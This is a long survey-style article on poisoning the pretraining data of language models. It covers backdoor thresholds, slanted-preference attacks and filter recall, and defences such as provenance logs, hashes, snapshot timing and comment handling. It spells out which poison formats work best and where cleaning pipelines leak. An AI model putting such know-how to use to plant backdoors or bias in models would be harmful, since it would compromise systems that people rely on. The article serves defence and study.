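The researchers emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figures are averages of three training runs, which differed widely. For the middle-sized model with the stronger trigger, the runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The poisoned models kept their general benchmark scores and also worked normally as agents. The largest chose the right first token of a command in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model.

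The poison's effect depended heavily on how it was written. Documents in ordinary prose that stated the rule linking trigger and command led to the 92.7% in the table, while imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the rule led to 3.2% for the same model and trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that from transcripts the model learns a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite, while from prose it learns something more like a fact, which it can use in any format. A filter that searches for transcripts would therefore miss the prose documents, which are the more effective poison.

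A poison rate of 0.1% meant about half a million short documents. With fewer, the attack was far weaker. For the largest model and the weaker trigger, success over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% in one run at 0.1% to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, produced no successes. Yet the 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. Making an agent issue a particular command evidently takes much more poison than making a model break down.

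How much more is hard to say. Hu and colleagues report no run of the largest model with the stronger trigger between 250 documents, which had no effect, and half a million, which led to the 92.7%. The threshold for their most alarming result could be almost anywhere in that range.

It is also unclear whether a constant count applies to this attack. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts given to the final agents, from the smallest model to the largest. The corpus grew with the model, as it did for Souly and colleagues, but there was only one run at each model size, and the results are too erratic to settle the question.

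### Slanted preferences

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so clean text on the same subject can counteract it. Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much short comments could shift a model's preference between two rival companies, using Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. They measured how strongly each model preferred sentences favouring the attacker's choice over the same sentences with the names swapped.

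At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference rose 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, the shift was only 2.6 points. The smallest model's preference shifted by 18.6 points before instruction tuning and was still shifted by 7.4 points afterward.

Graf and colleagues report their results by poison rate. Multiplying each rate by the size of the model's corpus gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens. When compared by that number, the shifts before instruction tuning follow a simple order.

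| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points |

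The smallest model, with 0.01% poison in its training data, and one eleven times its size, with 0.001%, were trained on about the same amount of poison, and their preferences shifted by about the same number of points. Before post-training, slanted preferences also seem to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data. The shift grows steadily as the amount of poison increases and levels off at about 20 points, without a sudden jump like the one between 100 and 250 documents. A filter that removes only some of the poison therefore still brings some of the benefit.

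These figures have two limitations. The poison for each pair of names consisted of only 40 short texts, repeated thousands of times to fill the larger quotas, and exact copies are among the easiest data for developers to remove. The tests used 20 items for each pair, so the two or three points that remained after instruction tuning could be due to chance.

### Why size strengthens one effect and weakens the other

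The two studies seem to conflict. The agent backdoor survived post-training better in larger models, while the slanted preferences survived better in smaller ones. Commercial models are far larger than any in either experiment, so it matters a great deal which pattern holds more generally.

One would expect larger models to be more vulnerable because they learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data significantly faster. Hu and colleagues also suppose that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. Among the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, one that made a model repeat its private instructions worked better in larger models, while the others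 showed no clear trend with size.

But a model that learns more from each poisoned example should also learn more from each clean one. This doesn't weaken a backdoor, because clean post-training data almost never contains the trigger. It could erase a preference for Boeing, though, because the larger model has also trained on more ordinary text about aircraft and may respond more strongly to examples of balanced answers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

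The form of poisoned text may matter as much as its aim. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, with and without speaker labels. That format is closer to the transcripts whose effect faded in the agent experiment than to the prose whose effect lasted. Real propaganda consists mostly of articles, but nobody has yet stated a slanted claim in thousands of differently worded articles and measured its effect after post-training. Until somebody does, a defender can't assume that post-training will remove slanted beliefs. The beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted still showed as a consistent bias after post-training, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

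### Other aims and larger models

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general faces quite different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They compared the perplexity of the two on clean text and found that the relative increase Δ follows an approximate power law in the poison rate ε:

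Δ(ε) ≈ C εᵃ.

C and a are constants fitted to the results. The damage depends on the share of poison, and no threshold separates safe shares from unsafe ones. Halder and colleagues prove that a broad class of smooth models would give a = 2, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length. Because the damage depends on the share, a growing corpus does protect against this kind of attack. To get a measurable effect, the researchers needed higher poison rates than backdoor studies use.

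Indirect poisoning is harder to filter, because the behaviour the attacker wants never appears in the poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues made models learn a secret answer to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the corpus. They generated the poisoned text by using optimisation to find tokens that would push a model's parameters in the desired direction. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and it did not lower benchmark scores.

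Bouaziz and colleagues developed their method to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. The same method would defeat any filter that looks for the planted behaviour itself, such as a search for documents in which a rare string precedes a command. Their rate of 0.005% is about thirty times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues, so hiding the behaviour may require planting more text.

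No public experiment has tested any of these thresholds on a model as large as those leading companies sell. The largest model in the gibberish experiment read 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 23 times as large. The number of poisoned documents needed held steady over a twentyfold increase in text. It is reasonable to plan for the same result over another increase of that size, but the experiment doesn't show that it would hold. Commercial training also includes stages that the experiments left out. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows what effect poison has in midtraining, where a single selected page carries much more weight.

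If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does stay the same as the corpus grows, a larger corpus is easier to poison, because it includes more websites where the attacker could plant text.

### The recall a filter needs

The threshold translates directly into a requirement for recall. If N poisoned documents reach the filter and the model can tolerate T of them, the filter's recall r must satisfy

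r ≥ 1 − T / N.

For the gibberish backdoor, T, the number of poisoned documents that can be left in the corpus, is at most 100. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, the filter therefore needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/2,500, or 96%. Because the larger models began to fail at little more than 100 documents, a careful defender might allow only 50.

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Recall needed to leave 100 | Recall needed to leave 50 |
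|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 40,000 | 99.75% | 99.88% |

If an attacker plants ten times as many poisoned documents, the filter may miss only a tenth of the share it could miss before. Common Crawl held about forty thousand pages from the Pravda network's English site in late 2025. Those pages are not known to contain a backdoor, but they show how many documents one determined publisher can put into a public archive.

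An attack that needs more poisoned documents is not necessarily easier to filter. If 2,500 documents are too few to plant a dangerous command in an agent, as the runs by Hu and colleagues suggest but do not prove, a filter facing the half million poisoned documents of their main experiment would still need a recall of 99.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", which is right for an attacker who can plant that many. An attacker who can plant only 250 is much easier to defend against, and securing the sources can reduce the number of poisoned documents, N, before any filter runs.

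The formula gives a minimum, because recall is an average. If a filter catches each of 2,500 poisoned documents independently with a probability of 96%, it will miss 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. It will miss more than 100 about half the time. To miss fewer than 100 about 98% of the time, it needs a recall of 96.7%.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. An attacker normally writes all the documents for one backdoor in a similar way, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss many. For example, a developer might test a filter on 25 kinds of poison, with 100 documents of each, and find that it catches every document of 24 kinds and none of the last. Its measured recall is 96%, exactly the required figure, but an attacker who uses the missed kind gets all 2,500 of their documents through. An attacker who can test the filter beforehand will find out which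 kind it misses.

The same problem limits how much a developer gains by combining filters. Two filters that each catch 80% of the poison together catch 96% if their mistakes are unrelated, because only 20% of 20%, or 4%, gets past both. But if both judge documents by style, they tend to miss the same fluent ones, and the second filter may add almost nothing. A source check and a content check are more likely to fail on different documents.

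Developers can always raise recall by deleting more text, but they also lose more clean documents. The recall target should therefore depend on the attack they most need to prevent. They should measure recall separately for each kind of poison and compare the lowest figure with the table.

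## Recording where data came from and keeping it unchanged

Controlling where data comes from can keep poison out of the corpus, so filters don't have to catch it. This works even when the poison looks like normal text, as the most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tested did, because normal text also comes from a particular website on a particular day. A developer can record the website and date, check that nobody has changed the text since, and limit how much comes from sites where strangers can add text.

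### A record for every document

Provenance starts when a crawler saves a page. The developer should log the web address, the date and time, the collector (its own crawler, a particular Common Crawl archive or a contractor) and a hash of the saved file. Each later step that changes the text, such as removing menus, should add a new entry and leave earlier entries in place.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says the log matters because developers are likely to discover poison only after training, if at all. Suppose a newspaper reported in June that somebody had bought the domain of a defunct pharmacy journal in March and altered its pages about zeltarin. A developer with a full log could find every document collected from that domain since March and every model trained on those documents. Without a log, the developer would have to search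 trillions of words for false statements without knowing their wording.

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. Such ledgers commonly include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. The agencies also advise developers to verify the database's certificate before every training run and abort the run if the check fails. This protects against an employee or intruder changing the data after collection, which checks on websites would never reveal.

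Hashes need little storage. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take up about 124 gigabytes, which is less than many laptops can store.

A provenance record shows who published a text, but it can't show whether the text is true. The NSA makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed details about a file's origin and edits, attached by its creator. If a typing error on a hospital's website gave the maximum dose of zeltarin as 400 mg, the page would still have a perfect provenance record. The record can still help a developer decide which documents to check for truth first.

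### How a hash check works

SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given number.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends SHA-256 as the defence against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the files there. When the dataset's maintainer first captures a file x, they compute

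h = H(x),

where H is the hash function, and publish h next to the web address. Anyone who later downloads a file x′ from that address computes H(x′) and discards the file unless the result equals h. The domain's new owner can serve any file they like, but only the original will pass. The most they can do is make the original unavailable.

The hash must cover the file itself. One release of LAION-5B, a list of about five billion image addresses, came with hashes of only the address and caption, which stay the same when somebody replaces the picture. COYO-700M uses a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values and so tolerates resizing, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

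Only two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, both of celebrity faces, came with cryptographic hashes before their study, and hardly anyone used them. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of the two and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. One of these scripts required the user to run a separate script to do so.

The researchers warned the maintainers, who then published SHA-256 hashes for six datasets: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Of the ten datasets, only COYO-700M and VGG Face still had no cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, but users have to turn the check on.

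That was the situation in 2023, and there seems to be no later public count of how many downloads include the check. In May 2025, the NSA still gave LAION-2B as an example of a dataset vulnerable to split-view poisoning. Its maintainers had published hashes by then, but hashes protect only the people who verify them.

### Where hashes fail

Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. CC3M originally had 3.3 million images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have thrown away 1.8 million images, most of them changed only in small ways such as resizing.

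The amount of useful material a strict check loses depends on the dataset. In FaceScrub, one of the two sets of celebrity faces, about 30% of the images that could still be downloaded had changed, and a face classifier recognised the right person in 88.2% of those. In PubFig, the other set, more than half had changed and the classifier recognised the right person in only 46.8% of them, which means many of the rejected images were no longer much use for training.

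Web text changes even more easily than pictures. A hash of a whole page stops matching when the site updates a menu or an advert, and even a hash of only the main text stops matching when an editor corrects a comma. A looser fingerprint that accepts nearly identical text would allow these edits, but it would also accept a page where someone had changed 40 mg to 400 mg.

A more basic problem is that a hash can only show that a file hasn't changed since it was first captured. If the page was already poisoned then, the poisoned text gets a valid hash and passes every later check. The maintainer of a curated dataset at least had a version that somebody considered good, but a general web crawl has no such version, as both Carlini and colleagues and the NSA point out. Developers who use Common Crawl should still verify hashes to confirm that their copy is intact, but they need other defences against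 pages that were already poisoned when crawled.

### Giving editors time to reverse bad edits

Someone who times a false edit to get into a Wikipedia snapshot needs it to stay online for only a few minutes. The defence is to make them keep it there for much longer. One way is to copy the articles in random order over a long period T. If a bad edit survives for a time Δ before an editor reverses it, the chance that the copy includes it is about Δ/T, so the share of articles protected is

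1 − Δ/T.

Carlini and colleagues put the average Δ for English at 2.5 hours. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would therefore protect about 90% of them.

This leaves 10% exposed, which may not be worse than the 6.5% the researchers estimate for the existing system. Their estimate is deliberately low, and a few very long-lived edits raise the 2.5-hour average. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes, and a copy made at a random time would include a five-minute edit only about once in 300 attempts. The 10% figure assumes that the attacker doesn't repeat the edit from other accounts.

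A holding period gives more complete protection. Wikipedia would copy an article, wait, apply any reversals that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. The moderators have to be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

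The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Two years later, the NSA still described the snapshots as happening twice a month at known times. Even if the schedule stays the same, developers can take a snapshot that is a few weeks old and use Wikipedia's published edit times to remove any changes that editors have since reversed. They lose a few weeks of new material, which matters little for an encyclopedia.

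These measures do little for articles with few readers or in languages with few moderators, because bad edits last longer there. They also fail if an edit looks correct to a human editor.

### Comparing captures of the same page

Most websites have no moderators, so a developer can't wait for them to correct poisoned text. An attacker who buys an expired domain that Common Crawl used to visit can get their text into every later archive for as long as they keep the domain. They can also link to new pages for the crawler to find.

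Developers can look for such changes by comparing captures. A domain is suspicious if it has a new owner and the text on its old pages has changed, the same combination that Carlini and colleagues searched for in image datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that new text from users appearing between crawls is another warning sign.

Neither method has a published test on a text corpus, and both will flag many harmless pages, since legitimate websites also change owners and publish new text. Pages without an earlier capture can't be compared, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive had none. Using these signs to choose pages for closer checking makes more sense than deleting everything they flag.

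### Ranking sources by who can write to them

For this purpose, who can add text to a source matters more than the source's reputation. A respected newspaper with an open comment section publishes whatever strangers write alongside its reporters' work. The proposals so far can be combined into a simple ranking.

| Who can add text | Example | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Named editors or staff | Academic journals, court rulings | Keep, and verify hashes or signatures where they exist |
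| Anyone, with others reviewing it | Wikipedia | Use an older snapshot and remove edits that editors have since reversed |
| The owner of the domain | Most of the web | Limit the amount, and treat a new owner as a new source |
| Any visitor | Open comment sections | Separate from the rest of the page, and keep little or nothing |
| A known manipulator | The Pravda network | Block every domain it is known to use |

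Blocklists are easy to apply, and DFRLab recommends filtering out harmful sources before training. It considers this most urgent for smaller developers and those who release open models, who are more likely to rely on public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously. Blocklists work well against the Pravda network because researchers already track its sites. They can't stop an attacker who registers a new domain, or buys an old one with a good reputation, and plants a few hundred pages there.

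An allowlist, which admits only approved domains, would stop the new domain. It would also exclude most of the 33 million domains in a monthly crawl, because nobody can review so many. Approval also has to lapse when a domain changes owner, or the new owner inherits the approval.

NSA calls choosing trusted domains "ad-hoc and insufficient" and prefers consensus, which means accepting only what many websites contain. The agencies' example is a picture and its caption. For text, the rule could accept a claim because the Pravda network's sites all repeat it, and reject a correct detail about a rare disease that may appear only on one hospital's page. A consensus rule would have to count independent owners, who are much harder to identify than websites.

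### Treating comments separately

Common text extraction tools remove menus and similar page elements but keep most comments. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages. They replaced these with planted comments in their own copies of the pages, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained after extraction with a tool used for Olmo 3's data. The tool treats comments as part of the page, so later filters evaluate a stranger's comment together with the article above it.

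The researchers propose extraction that recognises comments and either removes them or filters them separately. They haven't tested this, but it looks feasible because 85.2% of the pages with comments use WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. A developer could deal with most of the comments by recognising WordPress's layout.

They also suggest giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account. In a larger count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed this. If both figures hold for the whole crawl, such pages make up less than 1% of it, and a developer could drop them all without losing much text. Some of these sites may block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show, so the share open to automated posting could be even smaller.

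Dropping a page reduces the danger more than giving it less weight. If a developer keeps a random quarter of these pages, an attacker who planted 2,500 comments still gets about 625 into the corpus, far more than the 100 that are enough for a simple backdoor.

Removing all text written by users would be a mistake, however, because users' posts are the content of forums and question-and-answer sites, and they include explanations that exist nowhere else. For these sites, a developer could keep posts that come from long-standing accounts or have been online for some time, and apply stricter checks to the rest.

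### Limiting what one source can contribute

Capping the number of pages from any one domain leaves fewer poisoned pages for the filters to catch. If the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl were backdoor poison, a filter would need 99.75% recall to let through only 100 of them. A cap of 1,000 pages per domain would lower the required recall to 90%.

Such a cap would affect few sites, since the August 2026 archive averages about 65 pages per domain. But it would affect some of the most useful large sites, such as encyclopedias and government archives, so developers would have to exempt those after a review. The cap should limit tokens as well as pages.

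Limiting the number of pages taken from each domain works against floods of text but does little against small attacks. An attacker who needs 250 documents can put them all on one domain and stay under a cap of 1,000. A cap of 50 would force them to use five domains, which are easy to get. A publisher with 150 domains could still contribute 150,000 pages under a cap of 1,000, so a developer should apply one limit to all the sites it can trace to the same owner.

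### The cost in languages with little text

These controls are most needed in languages with little text, but they also do the most damage there. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, one megabyte of planted text would make up about 0.001% of the English part of CC-100, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, but 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

In a corpus that small, a few websites may supply most of the text. A strict cap per site would discard much of it, and an allowlist drawn up by people who don't read the language would probably leave out most local sites. Blocking state media could remove a large part of what remains in a language such as Uyghur. A model trained on too little clean text in a language will also perform badly in it, which harms people who speak that language even if nobody attacks the model.

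But a small corpus is also quicker to read in full. If one megabyte is 9.1% of the Oromo text, the whole is about 11 megabytes, or roughly 1.5 million words, which one person could read in about a hundred hours. For the smallest languages, paying several native speakers to review every source, or even every page, would probably cost less than designing automatic rules and lose less good text.

### Official guidance and what developers disclose

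Advice to keep a log is becoming part of formal standards. In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI published the final version of EN 304 223, which sets minimum security requirements for AI systems. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) includes a principle on documenting data, models and prompts, and a companion document explains how to assess compliance. According to the trade publication AI News, developers who train on public data must record each source's address and when they acquired it. The standard builds on the UK code, and the public-sector news service WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code to match.

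The American guidance has changed less. NIST still lists the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and names no successor. Its brief advice on web data is that providers should publish hashes and downloaders should verify them. NIST adds that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult", which is a good reason to secure the sources first.

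The NSA goes further and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it. Taken literally, this would rule out most small developers of language models. Yet the agencies also write that they can't prescribe precise methods for filtering at this scale, and they call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues showed that this doesn't stop a simple backdoor.

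Few outsiders can check whether large developers follow any of this advice. DFRLab, for example, could only test whether Meta's Llama had memorised particular articles. By contrast, the makers of open datasets such as FineWeb publish their sources and cleaning tools, so anyone can look up whether a particular page is included. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study the same information.

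Companies that build on someone else's model therefore have to trust what the developer says about its training data. The NSA advises them to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate covers only poison that somebody has already found, and a developer that kept no log of its data has little basis for issuing one.

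## What surface cleaning removes and what passes through it

Surface cleaning discards most of what a crawler collects, but it checks only the form of a page, so well-written false text passes about as easily as well-written true text. The Allen Institute for AI has published every step of how it built Dolma 3, its dataset for Olmo 3. As an example of what each step does, suppose a page on a health blog has an 800-word article on headaches, a menu and an advert. Below the article, a stranger has written, "Adults may take up to 400 mg of zeltarin a day." The safe limit for this imaginary drug is 40 mg.

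### From a saved page to plain text

Common Crawl stores each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extraction program splits the code into parts, such as headings, paragraphs and menus, and keeps the parts that look like the main text. It goes through each page once, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the amount of code.

Dolma 3 uses the extractor Resiliparse, and FineWeb uses Trafilatura. Common Crawl also supplies a ready-made text version of every page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this version kept too many menus and that models trained on it scored lower on benchmarks. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes another open dataset, DCLM, reports that the two extractors led to similar scores but that Resiliparse ran eight times as fast. On the blog, Resiliparse would remove the menu but probably keep the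 stranger's comment.

### Rules that count words and symbols

The extracted text then goes through a series of fixed rules. Ettinger and colleagues published the share of pages each rule removed and the share of processing time it took.

| Step | What the program computes | Intended target | Share of all pages removed | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Whether the web address contains a banned word | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% | 1.7% |
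| Length | How long the text is | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Symbols | The share of characters that are letters or symbols | Text that is not prose | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition | How much of the text repeats itself | Keyword spam and templates | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Line cleaning | Digits in each line, and stock phrases such as "items in cart" | Remnants of shops and menus | 2.8% | 10.0% |
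| Language | The probability that the text is English, which must reach 0.65 | Other languages | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Sentence rules | The share of sentences with many capitals or known junk patterns | Headlines, lists and debris | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Topic and quality scores | Labels for later use | Nothing at this stage | 0% | 24.6% |

Together the rules removed about 85% of the pages. Each rule compares a few counts from a page with a fixed limit. The result for one page doesn't depend on any other page, so a corpus twice as large takes twice as much work, and a developer can divide the job among many machines. The job took about 1,030 hours on a large rented server and cost about $11,300, or one dollar for every 22 million pages. The order of the rules doesn't affect which pages are kept, so Ettinger and colleagues ran the slow language check late, when fewer pages were left.

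Developers choose such rules because they improve benchmark scores. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse set of web pages on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, and derived 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on text filtered by each rule and kept the three that helped most. One removes pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, and another removes pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average score by about 1%.

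The comment on the blog passes all of these rules. It is a complete English sentence of more than 30 characters, ending in a full stop, and it sits on a page of ordinary length. The address rule doesn't catch it either, because the blog is neither spam nor pornography.

### Removing copies

The web contains many copies of the same text, partly because crawlers visit the same pages repeatedly. To find identical copies, the program computes a hash of each page's text and drops any page whose hash has already appeared. This removed 67% of the pages that had passed the rules and left 12.8 billion.

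Near-copies are harder to find, because pages that differ by one word have unrelated hashes. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion pages would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids this. It treats a page as the set of all its sequences of five tokens and defines the similarity of pages A and B as the share of their sequences that they have in common:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

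The program passes every sequence through a hash function and records only the smallest number that results. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number is J. For Dolma 3, the program does this with 286 hash functions and arranges the results in 26 groups of 11. Two pages become candidates for removal if all 11 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶.

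The program selects about 90% of page pairs that are 80% similar as possible near-copies, and about 1% of pairs that are 50% similar. Each page needs the same 286 numbers regardless of corpus size, so the computation again grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. The program then checks the selected pairs more closely and keeps the most recent page from each cluster of near-copies.

Removing copies is the most effective surface step against a publisher who posts one article on 150 sites, but it can miss some. The developers split the pages into 32 parts and compared pages only within each part, so a near-copy of the same article can remain in every part. FineWeb's developers removed near-copies within each of 96 crawls separately, so a page that stays online for years can appear dozens of times.

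Penedo and colleagues had a good reason for this. When they removed near-copies across all crawls at once, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and what remained was worse than what they had removed, with more adverts, keyword lists and bad formatting. People copy good pages, so a page without copies isn't necessarily good. An attacker can also produce pages without copies by varying the wording of every document.

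The rule that keeps the most recent page can even replace a true version with a false one. Suppose somebody republished a 1,000-token leaflet about zeltarin and changed 40 mg to 400 mg. The change would affect only five of the token sequences, so the two leaflets would be about 99% similar. If the program compared them, it would treat them as the same document and delete the older, correct one. The rule usually makes sense because most later versions are updates, but it applies regardless of what has changed.

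### A score for resemblance

The last step is a small classifier that gives every page a quality score. Dolma 3 uses fastText, a simple program that stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word or short phrase. To score a page, it averages the vectors of everything on the page and converts the average into a probability:

s = σ( w · (1/n) Σ vᵢ ).

Here vᵢ is the vector of the i-th word or phrase, n is the number of words and phrases, w is a set of weights learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The program looks up each word once, so the computing time is proportional to the length of the text. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors. A classifier based on a language model needs about 6,000 hours on GPUs, the much more expensive chips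 that developers use for training.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text. Their good examples were two collections of chatbot conversations, a set of instructions with answers, and explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) defines the score of such a classifier as how likely it is to place a document in the chosen set of good examples, so "quality" here means resemblance to those examples. Changing 40 to 400 in a document alters only one of the hundreds of vectors being averaged, so the average barely moves.

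*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, whose examples of good text included Wikipedia and books. The researchers scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference. The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam, and the question a student had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the essay's grade did. The filter is old, but Dolma 3's classifier works on the same principle.

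The same filter tended to give lower scores to school newspapers from poorer and more rural parts of the United States. Raising the cut-off to exclude more poisoned text would also exclude more honest writing by people who don't write like professional journalists.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested newer and larger classifiers trained on a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. They had another model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score rose for all three classifiers. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and a little over 7% of the rewritten pages passed a common cut-off that the originals had clearly failed. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have changed some of the content too. Even so,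 a page that gives a false dose in the style of an encyclopedia may well score higher than a hurried forum post that gives the correct one.

The score matters even more for pages near the top. For Dolma 3, the developers sorted pages into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% in each and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A poisoned page in the top group could appear seven times in the training data. It is unclear whether seven copies of a page do as much damage as seven different pages, but a defender should count poisoned documents after pages have been repeated.

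### How many planted comments survive

To find out how much planted text gets through all these steps, Graf and colleagues developed a method they call HalfLife, described in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive. If a page had comments, they replaced those comments with questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words and promoted one company over a rival. Then they ran the pages through Dolma 3's extractor and filters.

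| Stage | Share that survives this stage | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English only | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filtering stages together let through 28.8% × 40.4% × 47.1%, or about 5.5%. Multiplying this by the first two probabilities gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750.

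The rules and the language check let through 11.6% of the pages with planted comments, which is plausible given that they let through about 15% of all the pages Ettinger and colleagues started with.

The estimate of 0.13% is low mainly because most pages have no comments. Once a comment is on a page that Common Crawl saves, its chance of reaching the corpus is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. At that rate, an attacker would need comments on roughly 6,300 saved pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, enough for a simple backdoor. If the attacker can use only the 23% of these pages that accept comments without an account, the estimate falls to about 0.03% of all pages.

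Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. The 0.13% figure measures how much of the web is exposed, and an attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach it.

Other conditions could raise or lower the real figure. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting on saved pages to avoid harming real websites. They also posted comments on a test copy of WordPress on their own computers, and these survived saving and extraction. But spam filters and moderators on real websites would probably block some such comments.

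They also tested only one cleaning process. DCLM's developers kept only the top 10% of documents by quality score, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). If pages with comments scored like other pages, that cut-off would let through about a fifth as many of them as Dolma 3's. Companies that run their own crawlers may visit different sites and use filters that outsiders haven't seen, so Common Crawl can only approximate their data.

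Deduplication is another source of uncertainty. Graf and colleagues checked for duplicate documents and found that this made no difference, but a small sample from one crawl contains few of the duplicates that made up three quarters of Dolma 3's pages after the rules had run. Many of those duplicates were repeated captures of the same page, and deduplication normally keeps one copy, so its effect on planted comments is hard to predict. Dolma 3's developers also removed repeated passages from pages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, or about 500 characters of English. A comment of 37.5 words is less than half as long, so an attacker could post it on many pages without triggering this step.

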